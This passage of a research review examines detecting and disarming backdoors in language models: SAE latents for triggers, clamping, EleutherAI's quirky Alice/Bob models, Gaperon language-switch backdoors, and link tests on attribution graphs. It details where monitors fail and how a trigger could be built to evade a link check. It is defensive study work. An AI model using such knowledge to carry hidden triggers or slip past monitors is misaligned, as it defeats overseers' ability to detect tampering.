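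Those dictionaries had an advantage because the researchers had added the triggers to 1% of their training data. With the triggers in only 0.02% of the data, still twice their frequency in the company's messages, the best French latent from any dictionary at layer 15 scored 0.95, but the best in a typical dictionary scored only 0.32. At layer 26, the best latent from any dictionary scored only 0.30.

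Even dictionaries trained without any triggers could have latents that detected them well. At layer 15, the best latent scored 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries tend to miss rare directions, but a rare trigger can still be detected if it activates a latent that the dictionary learned from something else.

These results show that novelty can be a good clue, at least when the trigger is a fixed phrase in mock Latin. They are less encouraging for a trigger made of everyday words. The controls were translation requests and ordinary training text. They did not include the fake Latin phrases that Lasnier and colleagues used, so a latent for Latin-looking words could have scored well too. The researchers also knew the trigger and could choose the best latent out of tens of thousands. A rarity score has to add up all the latents, and the right one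 may contribute less to the total than the latents for a customer's unusual surname.

Interaction latents still have one advantage over the latents that fire on Finnish. They don't fire when a clean model reads the same trigger, so the words alone can't explain why they fire. If such a latent is also rare on trusted messages, a rarity score that rises because of it is responding to the backdoor's mechanism. The trigger doesn't have to be strange for this to happen. On Gemma's news task, relabelling attacks with a writing-style trigger had 29 interaction latents, not many fewer than the 35 for a rare token.

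### Resetting the unusual latents

Zeng and colleagues also used novelty to disarm the backdoors. For this they assumed that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's goal, so they couldn't select latents by their contribution to the output. Instead, they scored each latent i by how far its average activation on the inputs to be protected had moved from its average on a small clean set:

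sᵢ = |average on protected inputs − average on clean inputs| / (σᵢ + ε)

Here σᵢ is the latent's standard deviation on the clean set, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They replaced the activations of the highest-scoring latents with reference values from another model, which they call clamping.

Before clamping, the success rate of the attacks was above 90% in most cases. Clamping with a clean fine-tuned model as the reference reduced it to 15.4% or less in all 54 cases, and below 6% in most. A defender is much more likely to have the original model from before fine-tuning, and with that as the reference, the success rate fell to 28% or less. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed with the fine-tuned reference and dropped by at most about four percentage points with the original model.

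This is good evidence that a defender can use unusual activations to find latents that matter. It is weaker evidence for the four types, because clamping may have changed different latents from the ones Zeng and colleagues had sorted. Every replaced activation also makes the poisoned model more like the reference model, so clamping enough latents might disarm a backdoor even if few of them belonged to it. Clamping the same number of random latents would help test this. The researchers also report the lowest success rate they could reach without much loss of accuracy, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure success rates to find the best settings.

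The selection relies on averages, so it also needs many triggered inputs. If one message in 10,000 contains the trigger, the interaction latent's jump from 0.4 to 14.1 raises its average over the batch by only 0.001. If the same batch included a few hundred Finnish questions, the averages of the latents for Finnish would shift more, and the company would clamp those latents instead.

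## Whether existing detectors respond to novelty or to mechanism

If the triggered inputs in a backdoor experiment contain new content and also activate a new mechanism, a detector that responds to either will get a high AUROC, so the score doesn't show which one the detector responds to. EleutherAI's researchers had this problem with "quirky" language models, which answer questions correctly for one character and apply a faulty rule for another.

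### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built the first of these models. They fine-tuned eight language models on twelve sets of two-choice questions, one set at a time, which gave 96 quirky models. If the prompt names Alice, the model should answer correctly. If it names Bob, the model should follow a rule that is only sometimes right, such as one of these:

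| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one (12 + 14 = 36) |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains words from a list of 2,000 positive words |

The trusted set contained only Alice prompts, with questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. The detector was then tested on telling Bob's prompts from Alice's in the hardest quarter. This imitates cases where people can check a model's answers only on easy questions. Mallen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the model's answer from its activations at each layer, and used the Mahalanobis distance of the classifiers' outputs as the anomaly score. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95, and their AUROC was close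 to 1 on almost every dataset where the models clearly behaved differently for the two characters.

However, the trusted prompts and the normal test prompts all contained the name "Alice", while the anomalous ones contained "Bob", which never appeared in the trusted set. A detector could pass this test by flagging the unfamiliar name, and it would then have given the "Bob" prompts the same high scores even if the model had answered them correctly.

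### Sixteen names for each character

Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. During fine-tuning, the model learned which behaviour went with each name. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the last twelve of each kind. Every test prompt, normal or anomalous, now had a name that was not in the trusted set and a harder question. A detector that responded only to new names or greater difficulty should have an AUROC of about 0.5.

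With Mahalanobis distance on the activations of Mistral 7B, the extra names did not improve detection on any dataset except modular addition, and they made it much worse on many. EleutherAI also reran the original method, which uses classifiers that predict the model's answer. The researchers had thought the extra names might hardly affect this method, since a good classifier should ignore the name. But it also did significantly worse, so some of the earlier success must have come from the name itself.

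The new test still doesn't isolate the faulty rule, because the model has to recognise a name as Bob-like before it can apply the rule, and a detector may respond to that recognition alone. The modular addition results on Mistral suggest that this happens. Mistral hardly learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, yet one activation-based detector had an AUROC of 0.999. Mistral may have worked out Bob's answer without using it, but a computation that doesn't affect the output isn't a different mechanism in the sense that matters here.

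### Near perfect on sums, near chance elsewhere

Johnston and colleagues tested dictionary-based detectors on Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over ten datasets, the AUROC was 0.737 for the count of unfamiliar latents, 0.729 for Mahalanobis distance on the latents, treated as independent, and 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations, which uses no dictionary.

The dictionary therefore brought no overall improvement. (A dictionary trained on the quirky model itself might do better.) But an average of about 0.74 describes none of the ten datasets well:

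| Dataset | Unfamiliar latents | Raw activations | Did Llama treat Bob differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.986–1.000 | 0.964–1.000 | Yes |
| Population of cities | 0.481 | 0.491 | Yes |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.454 | 0.541 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.501 | 0.517 | No |
| Inference between sentences (NLI) | 0.496 | 0.532 | No |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.455 | 0.365 | No |

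On the last three datasets, Llama had not properly learned to behave differently for the two characters, so there was little for a detector to find, and a score near 0.5 should not be counted as a failure. Excluding those datasets, counting unfamiliar latents scores about 0.85 on average.

Population and Sentiment are real failures for the detectors, because Llama did change its answers for Bob and neither detector did clearly better than guessing. These two results show that a model can follow a different rule without raising its anomaly score. The arithmetic results show that a detector can do more than respond to new names, since the names were new on both sides.

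### Do the detectors fail in the same places?

Johnston and colleagues compared the AUROCs of different detectors across datasets and layers. The correlation between the count of unfamiliar latents and Mahalanobis distance on raw activations was 0.99. Based on this, they suggest that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares AUROCs, so it doesn't show that the two detectors flag the same prompts. Since most of the AUROCs are close to either 1 or 0.5, any two detectors that do well on arithmetic and badly elsewhere will be strongly correlated. For the five other datasets in the table, the correlation is only about 0.47, though five points are too few to tell us much. We can conclude that the dictionary didn't succeed on any dataset where raw activations had failed.

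Attribution-based detectors estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if each attention head's output took another value, such as its average, and then look for unusual patterns in these estimates. This is closer to the definition of a mechanism because it accounts for what the output depends on. One such detector had a correlation of 0.60 with Mahalanobis distance on activations, so the two kinds of detector succeed on partly different datasets.

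NLI on Mistral is the clearest example. The task is to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answers depend on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not". Johnston and colleagues used a score that measures how isolated a prompt is compared with its nearest neighbours. The score had an AUROC of 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on attributions. Detection worked on attributions but not activations much more often than the reverse.

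But attribution detectors were worse overall, and simply combining the two kinds did not help. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also reports that none of its more mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. So attribution seems to contain some extra information about the mechanism, but these scores did not capture it well.

### The distance between two centres

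EleutherAI found a good predictor of when activation-based detectors would work. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations on Alice's test prompts and on Bob's, and calculated

S = ‖μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)‖² / total variance of the activations

When S is 0.01, the distance between the two centres is a tenth of a typical prompt's distance from the overall centre. In Johnston and colleagues' results, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

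A large change in the answers did not reliably move the centres apart. EleutherAI calculated the same ratio for the model's output scores, and that ratio explained only about 9% of the variation in S. As in the refund network, the effect of an internal change depends on the weights that come after it.

Before trying dictionaries, EleutherAI had described two ways a quirky model might work. It might use different concepts for Alice and Bob, in which case different latents should fire. Or it might compute both answers for every prompt and choose between them at the end. The same latents might then fire for both characters, and only their effects on the output would differ.

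Some evidence supports the second possibility. Mallen and colleagues trained classifiers to read the correct answer from the final layer's activations. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.867 on Alice's hard questions and 0.862 on Bob's, so the models' activations held nearly as much information about the correct answer when the models had learned to give a different one. If most of the computation is the same for both characters, we should expect few unfamiliar latents.

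Sentiment shows that the information may be in the activations even when a rarity score misses it. On Mistral, an offline detector that also used the unlabelled test batch had an AUROC of 0.975 on this dataset. On Llama it had 0.789. Bob's prompts evidently differed from Alice's, but not in a way that put them further from the trusted average. (Anomalies were common in this batch, which makes offline detection much easier than it would be for the company.)

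### When the ordinary inputs move

In two datasets, the normal inputs changed far more between the trusted set and the test than Johnston and colleagues had intended, but they kept both to see how the detectors would perform. In Population, the easy questions are about large cities and the hard ones about small cities, so the correct answer was always "yes" in the trusted set and always "no" in the test. In SciQ, the correct answer was "yes" for more than 99% of easy questions and "no" for more than 99% of hard ones.

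On Population, the detectors worked well on Mistral. Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.947 at one layer, and another score reached 0.987. EleutherAI's plots of layer 16 help explain this. The direction of greatest variation in the activations separated Alice's prompts from Bob's, while the second direction largely separated the trusted prompts from Alice's hard ones. The model represented changes of character and difficulty separately, at least in this case.

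But Mahalanobis distance combines deviations along the two directions into one score. Suppose trusted prompts score around 0, Alice's hard prompts around 10 and Bob's around 13. The AUROC on the hard prompts could be close to 1, because Bob's prompts score higher than Alice's. Yet any threshold chosen on the trusted set would flag all the hard prompts, Alice's as well as Bob's. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult in this situation. For the company, every Finnish message could raise an alarm, even if a triggered Finnish message would score higher still.

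On SciQ, the shift may have reversed the ranking. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.365 on Llama, so normal prompts usually scored higher than anomalous ones. One possible reason is that nearly all the trusted answers were "yes", which makes Alice's correct "no" look unfamiliar, while Bob's mistaken "yes" resembles the trusted data. This explanation is doubtful for Llama, which hadn't properly learned Bob's behaviour on SciQ. It is more plausible for Mistral, which had learned it and also had a Mahalanobis AUROC below 0.5 (0.384 at one layer).

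### Questions on which Alice and Bob agree

Bob's rule often gives the right answer. If a review is positive and contains the word "wonderful", Alice and Bob both call it positive. Johnston and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for questions on which Alice and Bob agree and those on which they disagree.

The questions on which Alice and Bob agree are a better test of whether a detector responds to mechanism. When Bob's answer differs from Alice's, the activations may show that the answer is unusual, and a detector can respond to that instead of to how the model reached it. Khilar's backdoored model is a similar case when it correctly answers "Lima" because the user suggested it.

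In one of its methods, EleutherAI told the model that one possible answer was "no", repeated the question and measured how far the model's answer shifted. On NLI with Mistral, this method had an AUROC of 0.899 when the characters disagreed but only 0.382 when they agreed, so the shift wasn't a reliable sign of Bob's rule.

The activation-based detectors passed this check. On Llama, the count of unfamiliar latents averaged 0.747 when the characters agreed and 0.715 when they disagreed, and Mahalanobis distance on raw activations averaged 0.750 and 0.712. These detectors were evidently not just responding to wrong answers. They could still have been responding to the model recognizing a Bob-like name, which happens whether or not the characters agree. We also can't tell from a correct answer whether the model used Bob's rule on that question.

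### EleutherAI moves on

EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and gave its work on mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) a lower priority, though it left open returning to the problem with a substantially new approach. Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the datasets where detection failed, which may explain part of the difference in results. But Llama was still "unambiguously quirky", so these detectors could fail to reliably catch behaviour that matters in practice.

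Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests. That seems right, and the tests may be easier to improve. For instance, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* later reported a perfect AUROC on quirky addition, but it used the original two names and did not change the difficulty.

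### A test with all four combinations

A better test would vary content and mechanism separately, as in the refund network, and include all four combinations. Most of the material could come from the quirky models. For example, the trusted set could contain easy questions with four Alice-like names, and the model could learn to use Bob's rule only when a particular two of those names appear together.

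| | Normal mechanism | Altered mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar content** | Easy question, one trusted name | Easy question, the two trigger names |
| **Novel content** | Hard question or new language, one trusted name | Hard question or new language, the two trigger names |

The trigger pair would never appear in the trusted set, so a detector could succeed by flagging any new pair. To prevent this, the normal prompts in both rows should include other new pairs of trusted names, which don't set off the rule. Some prompts should also contain the trigger names where the model has learned to ignore them, such as inside a review. These prompts would show whether the detector responds to the names or to the use of Bob's rule.

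The researchers would also have to check that each prompt belongs in its column. They could train a second model on the same questions without Bob's rule. The two models should behave alike on the prompts in the left column, and differ on those in the right column whenever the correct answer and Bob's answer differ. Matching behavior on the left-column prompts would show only that the planted rule isn't responsible. The model might still handle a new language by something other than its normal mechanism, because both models may need extra grammatical processing. The researchers should therefore start with new content for which there is good evidence of shared computation.

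The results should include the false alarm rate on harmless novel prompts, at a threshold chosen on the trusted set. To see why, suppose three detectors each have scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold that produces false alarms on 1% of familiar, normal prompts. For the first detector, novel content adds 3 to the score and an altered mechanism adds 0.5. For the second, the two amounts are 0.5 and 3, and for the third, they are 10 and 3.

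| Comparison | First detector | Second detector | Third detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, novel and altered against familiar and normal | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| AUROC, novel and altered against novel and normal | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AUROC, familiar and altered against novel and normal | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| False alarms on novel, normal prompts | 75% | 3% | 100% |

The first comparison resembles the original test with Alice and Bob, where the name was new only in the anomalous prompts. It doesn't distinguish the three detectors. The second resembles the test with 32 names, where the normal and anomalous test prompts were equally novel. It reveals the flaw in the first detector but not in the third, though the third would be useless to the company. The third comparison and the false alarm rate reveal the flaws in both detectors.

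EleutherAI's data nearly allowed the third comparison. The researchers had set aside easy questions with Bob-like names, which they could have compared with Alice's hard questions. The names would still have been new, but the questions would have been as easy as the trusted ones.

### Controls in newer benchmarks

Some newer experiments include parts of this design. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tested standard detectors on two backdoors in Gemma 2 2B. When the trigger was a conspicuous tag, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.94 after the longest training. For the other backdoor, the trigger was a short biography of a software engineer, but every other prompt also began with a biography, which removed most of the novelty. This backdoor worked on 97% of the triggered prompts, but the AUROC was only 0.55, close to chance.

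Other experiments separately test how detectors respond to harmless novelty. *Watch the Weights* (2025) set its normal range using ordinary chatbot conversations and also measured false alarms on the MMLU exam. It reports flagging 93–100% of backdoor uses with a false alarm rate below 1%. Exam questions are a useful control, but they are only one kind of new content.

Research on harmful requests has gone further in matching the content. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) put the same kind of jailbreak wording around harmful and harmless requests. Monitors that read activations had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on familiar data, but on the matched requests a monitor called Latent Guard performed close to chance at its published threshold. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) similarly compares harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, and keeps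 the threshold fixed on new data. These benchmarks test whether a request is harmful, not whether the mechanism is unusual, but a MAD benchmark could use both methods.

Suresh and colleagues and Karmacharya and colleagues designed their dictionary-based scores to detect novelty, so they had no reason to test them on an altered mechanism with familiar content. The lack of this control is a bigger problem for methods meant to detect tampering. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a suspect model with a clean public one, but states that it has no formal way to separate tampering from harmless differences in how the two models refuse requests.

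*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the full design. It studies agents that read a screenshot and an instruction, then choose where to click or what to type. The backdoors make an agent ignore the instruction when a certain image appears on the screen. The detector first uses Mahalanobis distance to select steps whose activations are far from normal. For each selected step, it changes the instruction and blurs parts of the screen, then measures how much the agent's internal state changes. It raises an alarm if the state depends unusually little on the instruction or unusually heavily on one part of the screen.

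Kou and colleagues used three controls that the quirky-model tests lacked. They showed triggers to a clean agent, examined triggered steps where the backdoored agent did not take the attacker's action, and showed backdoored agents the triggers from other backdoors. In the first and third controls, the alarm rate stayed around 1% wherever the agent did not follow the image, apart from one combination at 3.7%. One agent followed another backdoor's image, which contained the icon the agent had learned to click. It clicked inside that image on 89.9% of steps, and the detector raised an alarm on 89.6%. The alarms therefore depended mainly on whether the backdoor worked, and a strange image alone was not enough to cause them.

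The additional tests helped most with a backdoor whose activations stayed close to normal. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, Mahalanobis distance alone caught 53% of the triggered steps that the agent followed, while the full detector caught 96%. Novelty still mattered, because the detector examines only steps that fail the first check. Kou and colleagues report that about 5% of clean steps were unusual enough to fail that check, and that the detector flagged roughly one in seven of those, compared with less than 1% of clean steps overall.

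They also tried six harmless changes to the inputs, and the false alarm rate stayed below 1%. But these changes did not make the activations fail the first check more often, so the result is little evidence about harmless content that the agent itself represents as new. If a company switched its agent to Finnish software, many more steps might fail that check. If the detector still flagged one in seven of them, the false alarm rate could rise to about 14%.

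## Causal tests on latents and on the links between them

Kou and colleagues caught more attacks by changing an agent's inputs and measuring how its internal state responded. With a sparse dictionary, an engineer can also change a latent inside the model and leave the message as it is. When the company's detector flags a message for its rare latents, there are three tests to try, and each covers more of the computation than the one before:

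- Dependence test: does the output depend on the rare latents?
- Sufficiency test: does the explanation fitted on trusted data still give the output when typical values replace everything outside it?
- Link test: do later latents follow from earlier ones by the relation learned on trusted data?

### Does the output depend on the rare latents?

The dependence test starts with attribution, which gives a cheap estimate for every latent at once. The engineer chooses a number M that measures the output, such as the model's score for approving a refund minus its score for refusing. The attribution of latent i is its activation times the rate at which M rises with it:

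Aᵢ = zᵢ × ∂M/∂zᵢ

This estimates how far M would fall if zᵢ dropped to zero. To check the estimate by ablation, the engineer sets zᵢ to zero, reruns the model and measures how far M actually falls.

The two can disagree because attribution assumes that the rate stays the same all the way down to zero. In the refund network, the message with a delay of half a week and both words gets €6. At that point the refund rises by €10 per unit of b, and b is 1, so attribution credits b with €10. It also credits the other word with €10, for a total of €20 on a €6 refund. Setting b to zero lowers the refund by only €5, because the ReLU reaches zero when b has fallen to 0.5.

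If ablation leaves the output unchanged, the rare latent probably didn't matter, and the company can give the alarm a lower priority. An unchanged output doesn't prove the latent was irrelevant, though. *Case Study*, an online assessment of the evidence on SAE latents, points out that other latents may compensate for the missing one. The dictionary may also have captured only part of what the model used.

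If the output does change, the engineer should check whether any other change of that size would have had the same effect. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to redirect the rhyme in short poems by suppressing the latents for the natural rhyme and adding one for another. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised the probability of the new rhyme word from almost zero to 0.48, but only at the last token of the prompt. Random latents also had their largest effects there, but none raised the probability of the word it most favoured above 0.000004. The size of the effect was therefore specific to the rhyme latent, although its position was not.

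A large and specific effect doesn't show that the mechanism is different, because a rare word's latent should affect the answer even when the mechanism is the usual one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which helped the model answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

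Suppose all the trusted questions were about cities in California. In a question about Dallas, the Dallas and Texas latents would be rare and the answer would depend on them, but the model would still find the state and then its capital, as it does for Oakland. The same applies to the Finnish word for "parcel" in a question about a parcel. The dependence test is therefore more useful for dismissing alarms than for confirming them. It also needs a rare latent to start from, and a backdoor built from common latents may not have one.

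### Detecting a trigger and controlling the response

Antoun and colleagues applied the dependence test to the Gaperon models' language-switching backdoors. They trained dictionaries on the outputs of attention layers and perceptrons and on the residual stream, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They then compared latent activations on three kinds of text:

- 5,000 English prompts with the trigger at the end
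- 10,000 requests to translate a text into the target language
- 100,000 ordinary texts from the models' training mixture, without the triggers

The translation requests help separate the trigger from the unusual content that comes with it. If all the controls were ordinary English, a latent for switching to French might fire on the triggered prompts and almost nowhere else, and be mistaken for a latent for the trigger. A translation request also calls for French but contains no trigger. If the latent fired once on each triggered prompt and once on each translation request, only a third of its firings would be on triggered prompts, and its F1 would be 0.5. A latent for the trigger would not fire on the requests, so its F1 would stay high.

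A high F1 shows only that a latent is a detector. Antoun and colleagues call a latent a causal handle if ablating it suppresses the change of language or adding it to prompts without the trigger causes the change. A latent is a candidate for the trigger mechanism only if it is both a detector and a causal handle.

For ablation, they set up to ten latents with the highest F1 to zero on 100 triggered prompts. This required replacing the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, which can destroy the backdoor on its own, so they counted a result only if at least half of the prompts still switched language under the reconstruction with no latents set to zero. For steering, they added one latent's direction to the activations on 100 English prompts without a trigger, at between half and four times an estimate of the latent's normal maximum.

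The table shows six results from layer 15 of the 8B model. The figures in each row come from a single dictionary, and the triggers made up about 1% of its training data.

| Trigger | Dictionary trained on | Best F1 | Switched language after steering | Switched language with trigger, before → after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 1% | 97% → 100% |
| French | Perceptron | 1.000 | 2% | 98% → 98% |
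| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | 82% → 3% |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 0% | 93% → 96% |
| German | Perceptron | 1.000 | 0% | 94% → 90% |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 0% | 92% → 0% |

Each of the six dictionaries contained an almost perfect detector, but only the residual-stream latents controlled the response. This fits the Gaperon circuit, in which the residual stream carries the signal.

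The German latents in the residual stream were necessary for the switch but could not cause it. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the models' training data, so adding one direction may not be enough to make the model write German. The same latent in that dictionary was the best detector for both triggers, so it can't determine the choice of language on its own.

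When only 0.02% of the dictionaries' training data contained the triggers, the best German and French latents at layer 15 each had an F1 of 0.946. But the best steering result was 7% for German and 95% for French, and ablation lowered the switching rate by at most 2 percentage points for German and 38 for French. These are the best results across several dictionaries, so the F1 and the effects may belong to different ones. Conversely, at layer 12 of the 1B model, no German latent had an F1 above 0.246, but ablation lowered the switching rate by up to 86 percentage points.

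Attribution was misleading for three latents after the last layer of the 8B model. They were among the 20 latents with the highest attribution on 92%, 92% and 68% of the French-trigger prompts. But steering with any one of them produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing all three changed the share of French continuations from 71% to 77%. These latents probably reflect a choice of language that the model has already made. This is a problem for attribution-based detectors, although their results did differ partly from those of activation-based detectors on the quirky models (a correlation of 0.60).

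A further experiment comes closest to the company's position, because its dictionaries were trained on data without triggers. At layer 15, one latent made the model write French on 91% of clean prompts, and another made it write German on 93%. The researchers couldn't test these latents by ablation, because the reconstructions alone had already cut the switching rates to 16% and 0%. Both may be latents for writing in those languages, with no role in recognising the trigger. Antoun and colleagues conclude that finding the route from trigger to response still requires examples of the trigger, which the company doesn't have.

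### Does the trusted explanation still give the output?

The engineer can run the sufficiency test without knowing the trigger. The engineer first finds a set of latents, called the explanation, that is enough to predict the output on trusted messages. For a new message, the engineer keeps the values of these latents and replaces everything else with values from a trusted message, much as in causal scrubbing. If the model makes the same decision when this is repeated with several trusted messages, the decision needed nothing outside the explanation, however many rare latents fired. If the decision changes, something outside the explanation mattered.

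This improves on the dependence test only if the explanation is general enough. If the explanation lists only latents for California and its cities, the test replaces the Texas latents with typical ones, the answer becomes "Sacramento", and the test raises a false alarm on the question about Dallas. The explanation must include something like "whichever latents represent the state". Dictionaries don't supply such groups automatically. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no latent that was active on all twelve. They group related latents by hand, which is slow and probably loses information.

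The choice of typical values also affects the result. If a latent is 10 on half of the trusted messages and 0 on the rest, its average is 5, a value it never takes. Copying values from real messages avoids this, but the result then depends on which messages the engineer picks. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several ways to disable a component and argue that their own method better measures its importance.

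A more serious problem is that an attack may work through latents that belong to the explanation. One of Zeng and colleagues' mixed latents rose from 28.7 to 52.9 when the trigger was present. If that latent helps to explain ordinary answers, the sufficiency test keeps it at 52.9, and the model may well still give the attacker's answer. The message would then pass the test, even though nothing in its content justifies such a high value.

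### Do later latents follow from earlier ones?

The link test checks where each latent's value came from. The engineer uses the trusted messages to fit a relation that predicts later latents from earlier ones, then compares its predictions with the actual values on new messages.

Suppose one latent, D, represents how late a parcel is, and a later latent, R, represents approving a refund. On trusted messages, R is about 2D + 1, with a typical error of 0.5. On a triggered message, D is 1 and R is 12. The relation predicts an R of 3, so the error is 9, or 18 times the typical error. A rarity score might miss this because R also reaches 12 on trusted messages about very late parcels. The sufficiency test would also miss it if R belongs to the explanation.

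A Finnish message also breaks a link, but it does so where the new words enter the computation, whereas the triggered message breaks one at the decision. The relation for D was fitted to latents for English words, so it predicts a value near zero, while the actual value might be 4. Given that value of D, R should be about 9, as it would be for an English message about the same delay.

An attacker could imitate this pattern with a trigger that raises D instead of R. The model would then treat the parcel as eight weeks late and approve the refund in the usual way. In both this attack and the Finnish message, unfamiliar input raises D and everything after D is normal. To tell them apart, somebody would have to check whether the message describes a long delay.

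A fitted relation can also fail on harmless messages because it extrapolates badly, as the capped refund formula did. Reading the relation from the model's own weights would be safer, and researchers attempt roughly this when they build circuits from latents.

### From latents to attribution graphs

Latents from SAEs at two different layers have no simple link, because the perceptrons in between mix each latent into many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) therefore explored transcoders, which approximate a perceptron with a wider layer in which few units are active at a time. Substituting transcoders for all the perceptrons gives a replacement model whose latents can act on one another directly.

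Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents also act on later layers, shorten the resulting circuits. They still imitate the perceptrons imperfectly, so for a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each perceptron's output as an error term and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The result exactly matches the original model's output, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this is guaranteed only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

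An attribution graph shows how this corrected model reached its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from node s to latent t is the activation of s times a weight, and the total input to t is the sum of its links:

input to t = Σₛ zₛ wₛₜ

The engineer can now run the link test on these contributions. Suppose the refund latent usually gets nearly all its input from the latent for delay, but on a triggered message it gets 2 from delay and 10 from another source. If the 10 comes from the latent for an everyday word, the graph shows a link that never mattered on trusted messages, even though both latents are common. If it comes from an error term, the engineer can't trace it further back, because error terms have outgoing links but no incoming ones. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational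 Graph* (2025) builds such a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, so checks based on links are possible in practice.

### How much the graphs capture

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through latents. The completeness score covers single steps. It is the share of each node's input that does not come from error terms, averaged with more weight on the nodes that matter most for the output. The replacement score covers whole paths. It is the share of influence from the tokens to the output that never passes through an error term. Small losses at each step compound along a path, so if 90% of the influence at each step came from latents and tokens, only 59% would get through five steps without meeting an error term.

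*CLT-Forge* (2026) presents software for training cross-layer transcoders and reports results for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3 8B. The transcoder divides a fixed number of active latents among the layers as needed, and its scores are averages over 100 prompts. Ameisen and colleagues' scores below are for one representative prompt on an 18-layer model.

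| Source | Variance left unexplained | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | about 11.5% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| *CLT-Forge* | about 20–30% | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 27% | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The models and prompts differ, so the table doesn't show a trend. But even with Zhuo and colleagues' improved method, almost 40% of the influence on Qwen's output passes through at least one error term, and that share could easily include a backdoor's influence. The dictionaries also leave the most variance unexplained in the middle of the model. With the same number of latents in every layer, more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 (of 36) was unexplained, and the new method reduced this by less than two percentage points. In the Gaperon circuit, the language probes missed the trigger's signal in the middle layers.

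Unusual content makes the gaps larger. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why it refused. They attribute the error terms to how much the prompt differs from typical text. If that is right, a detector that raises an alarm when a graph contains many error terms is again measuring novelty.

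The graphs also don't show why attention heads attend to particular tokens, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options, but not to the fact that option B was 1945. The Gaperon models use attention heads to assemble the trigger, so a graph of their backdoor could have a similar gap at its most important step.

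The links between latents are predictions about the original model, so they need to be tested there. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed latents, the effects one layer later were fairly similar in the original model and the corrected replacement, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers.

### The right output by the wrong computation

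A transcoder can also reproduce a model's output by a different computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that outputs the absolute values of a list of numbers. Each number needs two ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on random sparse inputs found this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an additional latent that detected this input and produced the whole answer, and the latents for the three separate numbers no longer fired on it. Training rewarded the transcoder for using fewer active latents, so it memorised the repeated input even though the original network had not memorised any inputs.

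A simplified version shows how this fails on other inputs. Take three numbers that are never negative, so that the network just copies them. A transcoder could have these four latents:

- For each number, ReLU(that number minus half the sum of the other two), which contributes to that position only
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which contributes equally to all three positions

The transcoder copies the input perfectly if at most one number is above zero and none exceeds 1. It also copies (1, 1, 1), using only the last latent. But for (1, 1, 0) it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is half the correct output. This error arises because the transcoder learned a rule that worked only on its training data. The network itself copied the numbers as it always does, so the error is not a sign of a new mechanism.

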